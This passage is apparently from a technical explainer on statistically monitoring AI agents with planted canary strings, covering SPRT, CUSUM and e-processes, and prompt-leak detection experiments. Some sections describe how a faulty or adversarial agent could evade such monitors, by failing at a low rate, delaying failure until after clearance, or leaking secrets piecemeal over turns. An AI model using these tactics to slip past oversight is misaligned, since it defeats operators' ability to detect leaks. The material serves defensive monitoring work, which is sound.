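The theorem covers only the average number of replies needed when the hit rate is exactly p0 or exactly p1, and the test can be slow in between. If the true hit rate is 4%, the evidence from hits and clean replies nearly cancels out, and the example test takes about 75 replies on average, hardly fewer than the fixed test. The Kiefer–Weiss problem is to find the test with the lowest worst-case average over all hit rates. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, solve it numerically for yes-or-no data and compare the results with SPRTs and fixed-length tests. The theorem also assumes that the agent is either healthy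 throughout or faulty from the first observation. The next section covers failures that begin at an unknown time and wrongly assumed rates.

### Overshoot

In the example, one hit raises the total by half the distance from zero to the alarm threshold of 4.554. An alarm always comes on a hit, so the total is usually well above the threshold when the alarm sounds, averaging about 5.5. Statisticians call the excess "overshoot". The estimate of 29 replies is too low because it leaves out overshoot.

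Exact values are easy to calculate for hits and clean replies. After each reply, one lists the possible numbers of hits among runs that are still undecided, along with the probability of each. One then moves every entry forward by one reply and removes those that reach a threshold. In the example there are never more than four entries on the list, so a spreadsheet is enough. The results are:

| | Wald's approximation | Exact |
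|---|---|---|
| Average replies, faulty agent | 28.9 | 35.5 |
| Average replies, healthy agent | 40.8 | 42.2 |
| Alpha | 1% | 0.44% |
| Beta | 5% | 4.7% |

The approximation is good for clearance, where the total moves in steps of 0.095 and can't go far past the threshold. It is poor for alarms, where the test takes nearly a quarter longer than expected to catch a faulty agent but raises fewer than half the false alarms the operator was willing to accept.

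An operator who doesn't need so low an alpha can lower the alarm threshold. If the test raises an alarm at a likelihood ratio of 50 instead of 95, the same calculation gives an alpha of 0.95% and a beta of 4.7%. The test then needs an average of 30.5 replies on a faulty agent instead of 35.5, which is within two replies of the theoretical minimum. The optimality theorem still holds, because the original test was the fastest possible for an alpha of 0.44%, which is stricter than the 1% the operator had asked for.

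Fischer and Ramdas offer a method for when exact thresholds are hard to find. Evidence beyond the threshold is wasted, so at each step the method multiplies the evidence by the largest factor that still keeps alpha within its limit. In their simulations with normally distributed data and no clearance threshold, this saved between 3.4% and 11.8% of the observations. They recommend the ordinary SPRT when its exact thresholds are known, as they can be here. Pabbaraju and colleagues trace exact results for yes-or-no data to Girshick in 1946.

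*Design and performance evaluation in Kiefer-Weiss problems* (2022) gives recursive formulas for the error rates and average length of any test with a maximum number of observations. *A Numerical Approach to Sequential Multi-Hypothesis Testing for Bernoulli Model* (2022) comes with R code that evaluates such tests, including SPRTs, by recursion or simulation. Simulation is more flexible if the observations aren't independent, provided that the operator can simulate the dependence realistically.

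Overshoot shrinks when the two rates are closer together. With p0 at 5% and p1 still at 10%, a hit adds only 0.693 and an alarm needs at least seven hits, so Wald's averages are much more accurate. There is no overshoot if hits and clean observations move the total by equal amounts and the thresholds are whole multiples of that amount, as in the coin problem. But when a canary fires rarely even on a faulty agent, a hit moves the total much more than a clean reply does. In the original example, one hit outweighs 24 clean replies.

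### Long waits and truncation

The test takes an average of 42 replies for a healthy agent, but it never clears one near reply 42. It clears 72% of healthy agents at reply 32, because they have produced no hits by then. One chance hit delays clearance to reply 57, which happens to 18% of them, and two hits delay it to reply 82, which happens to 6%.

Test lengths also vary widely for faulty agents. Half of the tests end by reply 27, but one in ten lasts more than 69 replies and one in 40 lasts more than 100. About 7% need more than the 76 replies of the fixed-length test. If every reply could leak something, the operator should consider these figures as well as the average. Most of beta comes from the earliest clearances. The test clears 3.4% of faulty agents at reply 32 because the canary has not yet fired.

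An SPRT will eventually stop, and the MIT notes prove that the chance it is still running falls at least geometrically. In the example, that chance falls by roughly two thirds every 25 replies. But the test has no maximum length, so an agent may finish its job before the test reaches a decision.

A truncated SPRT sets a maximum number of observations and forces a decision there. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test for the detection of a single electron spin* defines one for situations where the number of samples is limited. Truncation raises at least one of the error rates, by an amount that depends on where the test stops and what the operator does with undecided agents. If the example test stops at reply 76, about 7% of faulty agents and 9% of healthy ones are still undecided, and the options are:

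| Decision on undecided agents at reply 76 | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Clear them all | 0.4% | 11.0% |
| Alarm if the total is above zero | 0.8% | 7.1% |
| Alarm on them all | 9.3% | 4.3% |

None of these meets both targets. The fixed-length test of 76 replies meets both because it uses all 76 for every agent, whereas the SPRT stops early on most agents. Truncating at 76 also saves little time, less than two replies on average.

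A later limit adds far fewer errors. At reply 150, only 0.3% of faulty agents and 0.4% of healthy ones are undecided. The operator can raise an alarm on all of them and still have an alpha of about 0.8% and a beta of 4.7%, both within the targets. In this example at least, a limit at about twice the length of the fixed test removes the very long waits with little effect on the error rates.

### When one hit is enough

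If p0 is very small, a single hit can add enough to the total to trigger the alarm. For this to hold at any point in the test, a hit must raise the total from just above the clearance threshold to the alarm threshold. With the same alpha and beta, that distance is 4.554 + 2.986 = 7.54, so p1 must be at least 1,881 times p0. If p1 is 10%, p0 must be below about 1 in 18,800.

The SPRT then reduces to raising an alarm on the first hit and clearing the agent after 29 clean replies. This rule can be derived without likelihood ratios, since 29 is the smallest n for which 0.9^n is below 5%. If the monitor keeps going until the canary fires, the average delay is 1/p1, or ten replies. No statistical method can improve on that, because there is no evidence of the failure before the first hit. The only way to shorten the delay is to raise p1, for instance with more canaries or better placement.

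A long random string easily meets the condition if no legitimate process ever touches it, and whether p0 is one in a billion or one in a trillion then makes no practical difference. But if legitimate contact produces a hit once in every thousand replies, p0 is 0.1%, and with p1 = 10% a hit adds only 4.605. A single hit after even one clean reply then stays below the alarm threshold. By the rule of three, showing that p0 is below 1 in 18,800 takes about 56,000 clean replies.

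### Noisy canaries

The SPRT is most useful for canaries that also fire on healthy agents, such as semantic canaries, fuzzy matches, and known-answer probes that a healthy agent sometimes gets wrong. The number of observations needed rises steeply with p0. With p1 at 10% and the same error targets, the test needs on average at least 29 observations to reach a decision on a faulty agent when p0 is 1%, 50 when it is 2%, and 202 when it is 5%. In the last case a fixed-length test would need about 400, so stopping early saves about 200 observations rather than a handful.

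Mainuddin, Duan and Dong (2024), in *Detecting Compromised IoT Devices Using Autoencoders with Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, used the SPRT to reduce false alarms from a noisy detector of this kind, which looked for household devices, such as cameras, that malware had taken over. A neural network learned each device's normal network traffic and flagged anything it could not reproduce well. On its own, it wrongly flagged 3.57% of normal traffic on average. Feeding the flags into an SPRT cut the false-positive rate to about 0.5%, and the combined system needed fewer than five observations on average to detect a compromised device. Such a short delay suggests that the detector flagged most of the malicious traffic, so p1 was probably far above the 10% in the example. An agent that leaks only occasionally would take much longer to catch, even with the same p0.

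Mainuddin and colleagues also ran a separate test for each device. Pooling observations from many agents in one test provides data faster, but it can hide a single faulty agent. Suppose 50 agents write equal numbers of replies and one of them is faulty, with the rates from the worked example. The pooled hit rate is 1.18%, and the total falls by 0.067 per reply on average, almost as fast as if all 50 were healthy, so the test will most likely clear all of them.

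In *Sequential Defense Against Random and Intentional Attacks in Complex Networks*, Chen and Cheng (2015) address the same difficulty for computer networks. In their scheme, each machine reports whether it has detected an attack, and a central SPRT adds up the reports. They point out that an attacker may target only a few machines, so most of the others detect nothing. They therefore collect reports from the best-connected machines first, since losing those would do the most damage. An operator with too many agents to test separately could likewise start with the agents that hold the most valuable credentials.

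## False alarms against detection delay in continuous monitoring

The SPRT doesn't allow for an agent that works properly for months and then starts failing after reading a poisoned page. In the worked example, with p0 at 1% and p1 at 10%, it clears most healthy agents at reply 32 and stops. If one of them starts failing at reply 500, the test has already ended and won't detect it.

The operator could remove the clearance threshold and let the test continue, but the longer the agent had been healthy, the longer a later fault would take to detect. On a healthy agent the total falls by 0.071 per reply on average, so after 1,000 healthy replies it is about −71. If the agent then turns faulty, the total rises by 0.144 per reply and takes about 494 replies to return to zero. Starting from zero, it would reach the alarm threshold of 4.554 in only about 32 replies.

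Restarting the SPRT after every clearance is better because it keeps the total from falling far below −2.986. But if a failure begins when the total is near that level, the total still has to make up the deficit, which takes about 21 replies.

### CUSUM as a restarted test

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, removes this handicap by restarting whenever the total falls below zero. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, recounts. The rule is

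new total = max(0, old total + change),

where the change is the same as in the SPRT: +2.303 for a hit and −0.095 for a clean reply. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. It never clears the agent.

Zero is the right place to restart because the operator then gets the same alarm as from starting a new test before every reply, each with an alarm threshold but no clearance threshold. After 500 replies, those tests would have 500 running totals, but only the highest matters because it will reach the threshold first. Each new reply changes all the totals by the same amount, so the highest stays highest until it falls below zero. A new test, which starts at zero, is then ahead of it. The operator can therefore replace all 500 tests with one total that is reset to zero whenever it falls below zero.

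With h = ln 10,000 = 9.21, four hits in a row raise an alarm, because each hit adds ln 10 to the total. Five hits raise an alarm if at most 24 clean replies come between the first and the last, and six hits raise one if there are at most 48. Twenty-five clean replies cancel an isolated hit.

### Average run length

A monitor that never stops will eventually raise a false alarm, so alpha is no longer a useful target. The usual replacement is the average run length, the mean number of observations on a healthy agent before a false alarm.

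A threshold of h = ln B guarantees an average run length of at least B. On a healthy agent, a reply multiplies the likelihood ratio by 10 with probability 1% and by 0.909 with probability 99%, so the average multiplier is 1. Each of the imaginary tests therefore has an average likelihood ratio of 1. After n replies there are n tests, so the sum of their ratios averages n. An alarm requires one ratio to reach B, so the sum must be at least B. Since the sum grows by one per reply on average, this takes at least B replies on average.

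The guarantee is conservative. With overshoot and restarts included, the average run length in the example is roughly 30 times B, or about 300,000 replies for a threshold of ln 10,000.

The average run length also gives little information about when false alarms occur. A rule that sounds an alarm at the first reply half the time, and otherwise at reply 20,000, has an average run length of about 10,000 but would be useless. By contrast, CUSUM's time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution when the threshold is high, according to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021). With an actual average run length of 10,000, the chance of a false alarm is then about 10% in the first 1,000 replies and 63% in the first 10,000.

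*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) proves a related bound for a class of monitors built from running likelihood ratios. With a threshold of ln B, the chance of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most t/B. CUSUM belongs to this class when its assumptions hold, because its highest ratio never exceeds the sum used in the argument above.

### The delay bound

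Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated measurements whose mean shifts from 0 to 0.1 at measurement 500, a change too small to see by eye. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected it after 60 more measurements. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker, but it would have caused a false alarm at measurement 112. (The delay of 60 was also lucky, since the mean at that threshold is over 200.)

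Lorden showed in 1971 how good the trade-off can get. He measured a monitor by its worst-case mean delay, taking the least favourable moment for the failure to begin and the least favourable record before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is a total of exactly zero when the failure begins. He proved that, as the required run length grows, no monitor can do better than

delay ≈ ln(average run length)/D,

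where D is the mean evidence per observation from a faulty agent, and that CUSUM achieves this. In the running example D is 0.144, so an average run length of 10,000 gives a delay of about 64 replies, and 1,000,000 gives about 96.

Lorden's result holds in the limit of long run lengths. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure at every run length, provided that the threshold meets the false-alarm requirement with equality, as *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) points out. A threshold of ln B usually doesn't, because it makes the average run length longer than B. Lowering the threshold in the example from 9.2 to about 5.8 brings the average run length close to 10,000 and cuts the mean delay from 64 replies to about 40. For a run length of 1,000,000 replies, the same kind of adjustment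 cuts the delay from 96 to about 72. The simple formula is therefore a good guide to how delay grows, but at ordinary run lengths the delay can be shorter than it predicts.

Both results assume independent observations with known p0 and p1. Lorden's measure is also pessimistic, since few failures begin at the worst possible moment. Moshe Pollak's less pessimistic measure averages over the record before the failure. Xie and colleagues report that CUSUM has the same delay under both measures, though it is optimal under Pollak's only in the limit.

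### Why delay grows with the logarithm

A healthy agent reaches the threshold only through an unlucky sequence of replies, and raising the threshold by ln 10 makes such a sequence about ten times less likely. A faulty agent's total climbs by 0.144 per reply on average, so it needs about 16 more replies, or between one and two more hits, to reach the higher threshold. Each tenfold reduction in false alarms therefore adds the same delay, whether the run length goes from 1,000 to 10,000 or from one million to ten million.

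This makes very low false-alarm rates practical when traffic is heavy. Suppose 10,000 agents each write 10,000 replies a day, and each has its own monitor. An average run length of 1,000,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day across the fleet. Reducing that to one a day requires an average run length of 100 million, which by the formula means a delay of about 128 replies, or 18 minutes. For an agent that files one report a day, even a run length of 10,000 means a delay of two months, and the operator would do better to accept more false alarms or monitor something that can be observed more often.

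Delay is much more sensitive to D, which depends on the canary:

| p0 | p1 | D | Delay, run length 10,000 | Delay, run length 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.429 | 21 | 32 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.144 | 64 | 96 |
| 2% | 10% | 0.084 | 109 | 164 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.021 | 446 | 669 |

Doubling p1 from 10% to 20% cuts the delay by two thirds. To get the same reduction by tolerating more false alarms, the operator would have to accept one every 22 replies or so on average, instead of one every 10,000. Placing the canary better therefore reduces the delay more than fine-tuning the threshold does.

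### Base rates

The share of alarms that are genuine depends on how common failures are. Suppose an operator runs the SPRT on 10,000 agents, of which 10 are faulty, with a false-alarm rate (alpha) of 1% and a miss rate (beta) of 5%. On average, the test detects 9.5 of the faulty agents and raises about 100 false alarms on the 9,990 healthy ones, so about 9% of the alarms are genuine.

(The example test's true alpha is 0.44%, because of overshoot. That gives 44 false alarms, and about 18% of all alarms are genuine.)

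For half of the alarms to be genuine, the 9.5 genuine alarms must be matched by 9.5 false ones, which requires an alpha of about 0.00095. By Wald's approximation, the mean wait to detect a faulty agent then rises from 29 replies to about 44. For 90% to be genuine, alpha has to be about 0.0001 and the wait is about 59 replies, so the wait again grows only logarithmically as alpha falls.

The odds against a randomly chosen agent being faulty are 999 to 1, so for half the alarms to be genuine, the threshold must be a likelihood ratio of about 999, which is enough to cancel those odds. An operator who doesn't know whether 10 or 100 agents in 10,000 are faulty can assume 10 and collect about 15 more replies, which takes little effort compared with investigating dozens of healthy agents.

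In continuous monitoring, we compare the average run length with the time between real failures. If each agent fails about once in a million replies and the average run length is 10,000 replies, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real one. For false and real alarms to be equally common, the average run length has to be 1,000,000 replies.

A team that investigates a hundred false alarms for each real one will probably stop investigating carefully, and the time alarms wait in the queue then adds to the detection delay. Waiting for 96 replies before raising an alarm may therefore be faster overall than waiting for 64, if people act on the later alarm but would ignore the earlier one.

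### When the true hit rate is not the assumed one

The calculations so far assume that a faulty agent triggers the canary on 10% of its replies. The true rate may be lower, for example if real attacks are subtler than those in the operator's tests.

At a hit rate of p, the total changes by an average of 2.303p − 0.095(1 − p) per reply. This is zero at p = 0.0953/2.398, or just under 4%. Below that rate, the total falls on average, favouring the conclusion that the agent is healthy, even if the hit rate is three times the healthy rate of 1%. This happens because the test compares only hit rates of 10% and 1%, and a record with 3% hits is more likely under a rate of 1%.

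CUSUM discards evidence below zero, so it can still detect such a failure through a chance cluster of hits, but it may take very long. These approximate figures are for a threshold of ln 10,000 and allow for overshoot:

| True hit rate | Mean change in the total per reply | Mean replies before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.144 | 64 |
| 5% | +0.025 | 240 |
| 4% | about 0 | 450 |
| 3% | −0.023 | 1,500 |
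| 2% | −0.047 | 8,000 |
| 1% (healthy) | −0.071 | 300,000 |

The delay also responds differently to the threshold on either side of a 4% hit rate. *An CUSUM Test with Observation-Adjusted Control Limits in Change Detection* (2023) shows that, for a variant of CUSUM, the mean time to an alarm grows linearly with the threshold after a large change, with the square of the threshold after a medium one, and exponentially after a small one. A medium change is equally far from the two assumed distributions, which in the example means a 4% rate. The delay therefore grows only logarithmically as false alarms become rarer if the failure produces a hit rate above 4%. At a true hit rate of 2%, raising the threshold from ln 10,000 to ln 1,000,000 lengthens the delay from about 8,000 replies to about 100,000.

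The 2% row also shows the effect of a wrong p0. If a healthy agent triggers the canary on 2% of its replies instead of the assumed 1%, false alarms come about every 8,000 replies instead of every 300,000. This error of one percentage point brings the average run length below the guaranteed 10,000, despite the safety margin in the threshold.

### Covering several hit rates at once

An operator can assume a lower p1. With p1 set to 4%, the break-even rate falls to about 2.2%. The delay given by the formula then rises from about 64 replies to about 83 for a failure that actually produces 10% hits, and falls from about 450 to about 355 for one that produces 4%.

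To avoid choosing a single value of p1, the monitor can use a mixture, which is a weighted average of the likelihood ratios for several possible values. On a healthy agent each ratio has an expected value of 1, so the mixture does too, and the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

A simple version runs four CUSUMs side by side, for p1 = 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and raises every threshold by ln 4. The average run length is still at least 10,000. A 10% failure, the rate the operator expected, now takes about 73 replies to detect instead of 64, while a 2% failure takes about 2,700 instead of 8,000. According to the delay formula, even a monitor designed for a 2% rate would need about 2,400 replies, so nearly all of that delay is due to weak evidence rather than to not knowing the rate in advance.

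Xie and colleagues also describe the generalised likelihood ratio, which uses whichever hit rate best fits the data since each possible starting point. It needs no list of rates or weights, but the operator generally can't update it from a single stored total and has to go back over earlier observations, so practical versions look back only a limited distance. For a canary, running a few CUSUMs in parallel is simpler and probably loses little.

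### Observations that depend on each other

Most of the theory assumes that replies are independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that deployed language models should be treated as dependent processes. Each reply is conditioned on earlier messages, retrieved documents and tool results, and users adapt their questions to previous answers. Xie recommends scoring each interaction and monitoring the scores for a change, using methods that allow for this dependence.

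Dependence between replies can break the false-alarm guarantee. Suppose a healthy agent prints the fake key only when a developer debugs it. This happens once in every 400 replies, and the agent then prints the key in four replies in a row. The average hit rate is 1%, as assumed, but four consecutive hits reach the threshold of ln 10,000, so every debugging session sets off a false alarm. The average run length is therefore about 400 replies instead of 10,000.

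In this case the operator can score each session as a whole, counting it as a hit if the key appears at least once. Four hits in a row within a session then count as one. The detection delay is then measured in sessions and may be much longer.

The general remedy is to calculate each likelihood ratio from conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of a hit given everything that came before. Xie and colleagues describe a CUSUM of this kind. Under this method, a second hit in a debugging session would add almost no evidence, because the first hit already made it likely. But the operator has to know how hits cluster in both healthy and faulty agents, and usually has few faulty agents to learn from.

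Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025) explain in *Change, dependence, and discovery* that the proof of the SPRT's exact optimality also fails for dependent data. In 1981 Tze Leung Lai proved that the SPRT is still close to optimal for such data when both error rates are very small, provided that the average evidence per observation converges quickly enough to a constant. An agent whose tasks keep changing may not satisfy that condition.

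### E-processes and Ville's inequality

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is never negative and whose average on a healthy agent is at most 1, no matter what rule decides when to stop. It works like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets before each reply that the agent is faulty, at odds that are fair or worse for the gambler if the agent is healthy. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the agent isn't healthy. The likelihood ratio of the SPRT is an e-process.

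By Ville's inequality, an e-process run on a healthy agent has at most a 1/B chance of ever reaching B. An operator who raises an alarm when the value reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over the agent's whole life. This bound holds even if the operator checks the value after every reply and stops or continues for any reason.

Ordinary significance tests don't allow repeated checking. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who keeps checking a p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance, will eventually reject a true hypothesis. They use e-processes for audits in which a person picks each test case after seeing the previous results, and report that such audits sometimes reach a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. An operator who sends known-answer probes to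 an agent works similarly, adding probes where the last answers looked odd.

An e-process also relaxes the independence assumption, but not completely. If the chance of a hit on the next reply, given the record so far, is r, then that reply multiplies the example's likelihood ratio by an average of

1 + (r − p0)(p1 − p0)/(p0(1 − p0)).

This is at most 1 as long as r never exceeds p0. A healthy agent's hit rate may vary from reply to reply and depend on the past in any way, but it must stay at or below p0 at every step, not just on average. The debugging agent violates this condition because after its first hit the next one is nearly certain, and no choice of threshold would restore the guarantee.

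A lifetime guarantee is stricter than an average run length, which, as Ramdas notes, allows a false alarm to be certain eventually, but it makes the detection delay depend on when the failure begins. A single e-process that starts with the agent accumulates evidence of good behaviour, as the SPRT does. The operator can instead start a new test at every reply and divide the 1% allowance among them. For instance, the test that starts at reply k can receive a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), since these shares add up to 1. That test needs a threshold of ln(100k(k + 1)). A failure that begins at reply 1,000 takes about 128 replies to detect, and one that begins at reply 1,000,000 takes about 223. An ordinary CUSUM has the same mean delay at any age if its total is zero when the failure begins. A lifetime guarantee may be worth having for an agent that runs for a week, but for one that runs indefinitely,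 an occasional false alarm is usually preferable to the longer delays.

### Adversaries who keep their failure rate low

An agent or attacker that knows about the monitor may change its behaviour. A test that stops after clearing an agent offers no protection against failures postponed until afterwards. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a stricter test still has this weakness if it clears healthy systems just as often. Continuing to observe after clearance helps, as does restricting what an adversary can still reach.

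Under continued monitoring, an adversary can fail less often. Singh compares two monitors that keep one running count throughout a deployment and permanently stop the system if they raise an alarm. One assumes a single failure rate. If the true rate lies between the healthy rate and this monitor's break-even rate, the expected number of excess failures grows in proportion to the deployment's length. In the running example, Singh's formula gives a break-even rate of just under 4%.

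The other monitor uses a mixture over many rates. Singh proves that it limits excess failures to roughly the square root of the deployment's length, whatever the adversary does, even if the adversary can see the monitor's current total. In a deployment 100 times as long, the single-rate monitor can allow 100 times as many excess failures, while the mixture allows only slightly more than 10 times as many. This is because, when the excess failure rate is small, evidence grows with the square of that rate. Halving the excess rate makes detection take about four times as long, so the adversary can keep failing for longer only by failing less often.

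The proven limit on excess hits is loose over short periods. With p0 = 1% and alpha = 1%, Singh's formula gives a limit of about 440 in 10,000 replies, but an agent with a steady 3% hit rate would produce only 200 excess hits. Over a million replies, the limit is about 4,600, while the same agent would produce 20,000 if nobody stopped it. So the guarantee starts to matter only in long deployments, though the monitor may perform better than guaranteed before then.

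Singh's single-rate monitor doesn't restart, so favourable evidence accumulates in it without limit. CUSUM restarts, and a cluster of hits will eventually lead it to catch a steady low-rate failure, as the table of true hit rates shows. But failures with lower hit rates produce more excess hits before the alarm. At a threshold of ln 10,000, an agent with a 10% hit rate produces about 6 more hits than a healthy agent would by the time the alarm sounds, and an agent with a 2% hit rate produces about 80 more.

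Setting p0 above the true healthy rate prevents false alarms, but an adversary can use the gap. If a healthy agent's true rate is 0.2% and the operator enters 1%, the monitor treats an extra 8,000 hits per million replies as normal, and no mixture over p1 will change that. Singh's guarantee also depends on records that the adversary can't alter, and it doesn't undo harm done before the alarm. If a single leaked credential can cause serious damage, limiting the number of leaks isn't enough, and the operator has to prevent the first one by other means.

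## Experiments with planted strings

Measured hit rates for planted strings range from 0% to nearly 100%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the experimenters counted as an attack and whether the leaked text included the canary.

### Leaks that leave the canary behind

*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) tests the canary checks in Vigil and Rebuff, two open-source tools for detecting prompt injection. The checks look for prompt leaks, in which a user gets an application to reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. For each conversation, the tool generates a random hexadecimal string (16 characters in Vigil, 8 in Rebuff), encloses it in special characters and puts it in front of the system prompt. It then searches the replies for the string.

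Gakh and Bahsi tested an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to answer questions about stored documents. They prepared 1,000 attack prompts in each of 11 classes, from plain requests to combinations of known tricks, and kept only those they had confirmed would make the agent leak its instructions. They added 1,000 benign prompts. Each observation is one prompt with its reply.

Vigil's check caught none of the 11,000 leaks. Rebuff's caught about 1% of the leaks in four classes and 0%, after rounding, in the other seven. The model had recited its instructions but left out the canary, so the tools had nothing to match. Of the three factors that make up p1, the chance of touching the canary was close to zero, so a better matching rule would not have helped.

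Gakh and Bahsi suspect that the model didn't treat the string as part of its instructions. When they tried prompts by hand, the model seemed to read Vigil's special characters as the marks around comments in code. Moving Vigil's canary into the middle of the instructions made no difference.

They detected more leaks when they told the model about the canary. They added a line to the end of the system prompt in Rebuff's version, calling the string a secret and telling the model to include it only if someone asked for that text or for its instructions. Detection rose to between 41% and 94%, depending on the class of attack, and averaged 72%. Plain requests were the hardest to catch. The modified check works only if the model follows the added line despite an attacker's other instructions, so the rates may not hold for another model.

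The added line also makes the model more likely to mention the canary in an innocent conversation. Gakh and Bahsi report no false-positive rate for the modified check alone, but their other figures imply a rate between 0.6% and 1.6%, if the scanners behaved the same way in the combined tests as on their own. Rebuff raises an alarm whenever any of its four scanners fires, and it raised 34 false alarms on the 1,000 benign prompts. The other three scanners account for at most 28 of these, so at least 6 came from the canary check. Gakh and Bahsi's own combination of scanners also raises an alarm whenever the canary check fires, and it raised 16 false alarms, so the canary check caused at most 16. At these rates, a service with 10,000 benign prompts a day would get 60 to 160 false alarms a day from the check.

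An operator can also search replies for the text of the system prompt itself. This takes more computation, but it still works when the model leaves out the canary. Neither method detects instructions that the model has disguised or reworded.

### Why one detector scores both 100% and 30%

Gakh and Bahsi's rates are for prompts that had already worked on GPT-3.5-turbo. The same prompts extracted the instructions only about 2% of the time from GPT-4o and 19% of the time from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the modified check had caught 72% of the leaks from GPT-4o, it would have fired on about 1.4% of the attack prompts, mainly because the model resisted most of them rather than because the check missed leaks.

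Chauhan and Revankar report a detection rate per attack prompt. They drew the prompts from four public collections of prompt injections, 2,439 in all, and used a subset that excluded anything they had trained on. Their models were Qwen-2.5 (in two sizes), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, along with closed models for the methods that need no access to a model's internals. The benign set had 1,000 prompts with ordinary tool requests and retrieved text that contained no secrets. These are the results for single prompts:

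| Method | Attacks detected | False-positive rate | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 0.60 | 0.15 | 120 ms |
| Output sanitiser | 0.55 | 0.08 | 50 ms |
| Canary text detector | 0.30 | 0.00 | 2 ms |
| Canary detector and input filter | 0.82 | 0.15 | 122 ms |
| Canaries and leakage score | 0.71 | 0.008 | 14 ms |
| Activation probe | 0.88 | 0.015 | 1 ms |
| Full system | 0.94 | 0.018 | 16 ms |

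The activation probe is a classifier that reads the model's internal state just before the model starts to write. It can therefore detect an attack even if the model then encodes the credential, but it requires access to the model's internals.

On a small set of scenarios, whose size Chauhan and Revankar do not give, the canary detector had a recall of 100%, and it caught 99% of single leaked canaries. These figures measure recognition, the last of the three factors in p1, while the 30% covers all three. If the detector recognises 99% of the canaries that reach it intact, only about 30% of the attack prompts produced an intact canary in the output.

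The other 70% could include attacks that extracted only a real credential, attacks that made the model disguise the canary, and attacks that failed. Chauhan and Revankar don't say how many of the prompts extracted anything. A failed attack counts as a miss for a canary detector, whereas an input filter can still score a detection by flagging the prompt. If half the attacks failed, for example, the canary detector caught 60% of the real leaks.

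Adding the canary detector to the input filter raised detection from 60% to 82%, with no visible increase in false positives. If the combined system raises an alarm whenever either part does, the canaries caught 22 of every 40 attacks that the filter missed. So a detector that has a low detection rate on its own and adds 2 milliseconds per reply can still be worth using, because it catches attacks that the filter doesn't.

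Planted credentials can work much better when the attacker needs a key and finds the planted one first. The 95% rate that Ghifiardi measured is per session, with up to eight requests allowed in each. The alarm went off when the attacking model used the key, not when it wrote the key down. In separate trials with several agents, the service cut off three of them 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving them the bait.

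Ghifiardi also ran 20 sessions in which the service had closed the leak and planted nothing. The attacking model exported no records in those sessions or in the 20 with the canary, but it exported records in all 20 with the original leak. Closing the leak was therefore enough to prevent the theft in this experiment. The canary added only the alarm and the ability to cut off the attacker.

### What a rate of 0.00 can establish

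The canary detector had a false-positive rate of 0.00 on the 1,000 benign prompts, which most likely means that it raised no false alarms. But up to four false alarms would also round to 0.00. The 95% upper limit on p0 is 0.3% if there were none (by the rule of three) and about 0.9% if there were four.

Both limits are low for a single prompt, and they show that this detector raises far fewer false alarms than the input filter, but not that most of its alarms would be genuine. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the detector catches 30% of attacks. All alarms would be genuine if p0 were zero, about 9% if it were 0.3%, and about 3% if it were 0.9%, and the test is compatible with all three values.

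The benign set also provides little evidence about legitimate contact. As described, it contains ordinary tool requests that would not lead an agent to print its whole configuration.

Chauhan and Revankar also calibrate the detector by setting its threshold from its scores on held-out benign text. The method guarantees that a chosen share of future benign text will score below the threshold, if that text resembles the calibration text. They chose 99%, so the guarantee alone would allow one false alarm in every 100 benign outputs.

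A test that finds no leaks can be just as hard to interpret. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) planted secrets and recorded a model's most probable output for each of the 4,096 possible prompts. They did this for many pairs of a secret and a model version, and in 30 pairs at least one prompt leaked the secret. An audit that tried only 256 randomly chosen prompts on each of these 30 pairs would have missed every leak in 41% of them on average.

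This is because some secrets leak on only a few prompts. If only one of the 4,096 prompts leaks, a random audit of 256, or one sixteenth of the total, misses it 94% of the time. About 46 prompts have to leak before the chance of missing them all falls to about 5%. An attacker who searches for leaking prompts may find one much sooner than a random audit would.

Feng and Stiller also found that, for one of 48 pairs, the verdict on whether any prompt leaked changed when they ran the prompts in batches instead of one at a time. Repeating the one-at-a-time runs reproduced every output, so random variation did not cause the difference. An operator should therefore test a canary with the deployed agent's serving set-up.

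### Leaks spread over many turns

Exact matching fails if the agent alters the canary or reproduces only part of it. A fuzzy matching stage like the one Morla and colleagues use helps when one piece of text contains small errors, but not when an attacker extracts a secret in small portions over a conversation.

Chauhan and Revankar's 50 synthetic 20-turn conversations contain leaks of this kind. Each conversation includes four to eight attempts to extract a little of the secret (6.1 on average). Their running leakage score caught 90% of the conversations, at turn 9.0 on average. Searching for planted honeytokens caught 6% (3 of 50). Llama Guard, a general safety classifier that judged each turn separately, caught 12%, typically at turn 18.

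To compute the score, which the paper calls NIMBUS, a trained neural network called a critic compares each reply with the true secret context and 16 false ones. It divides its belief among the 17 according to how well each fits the reply and the conversation so far. If the true context receives a share s, the score for that turn is

log2(17 × s) bits.

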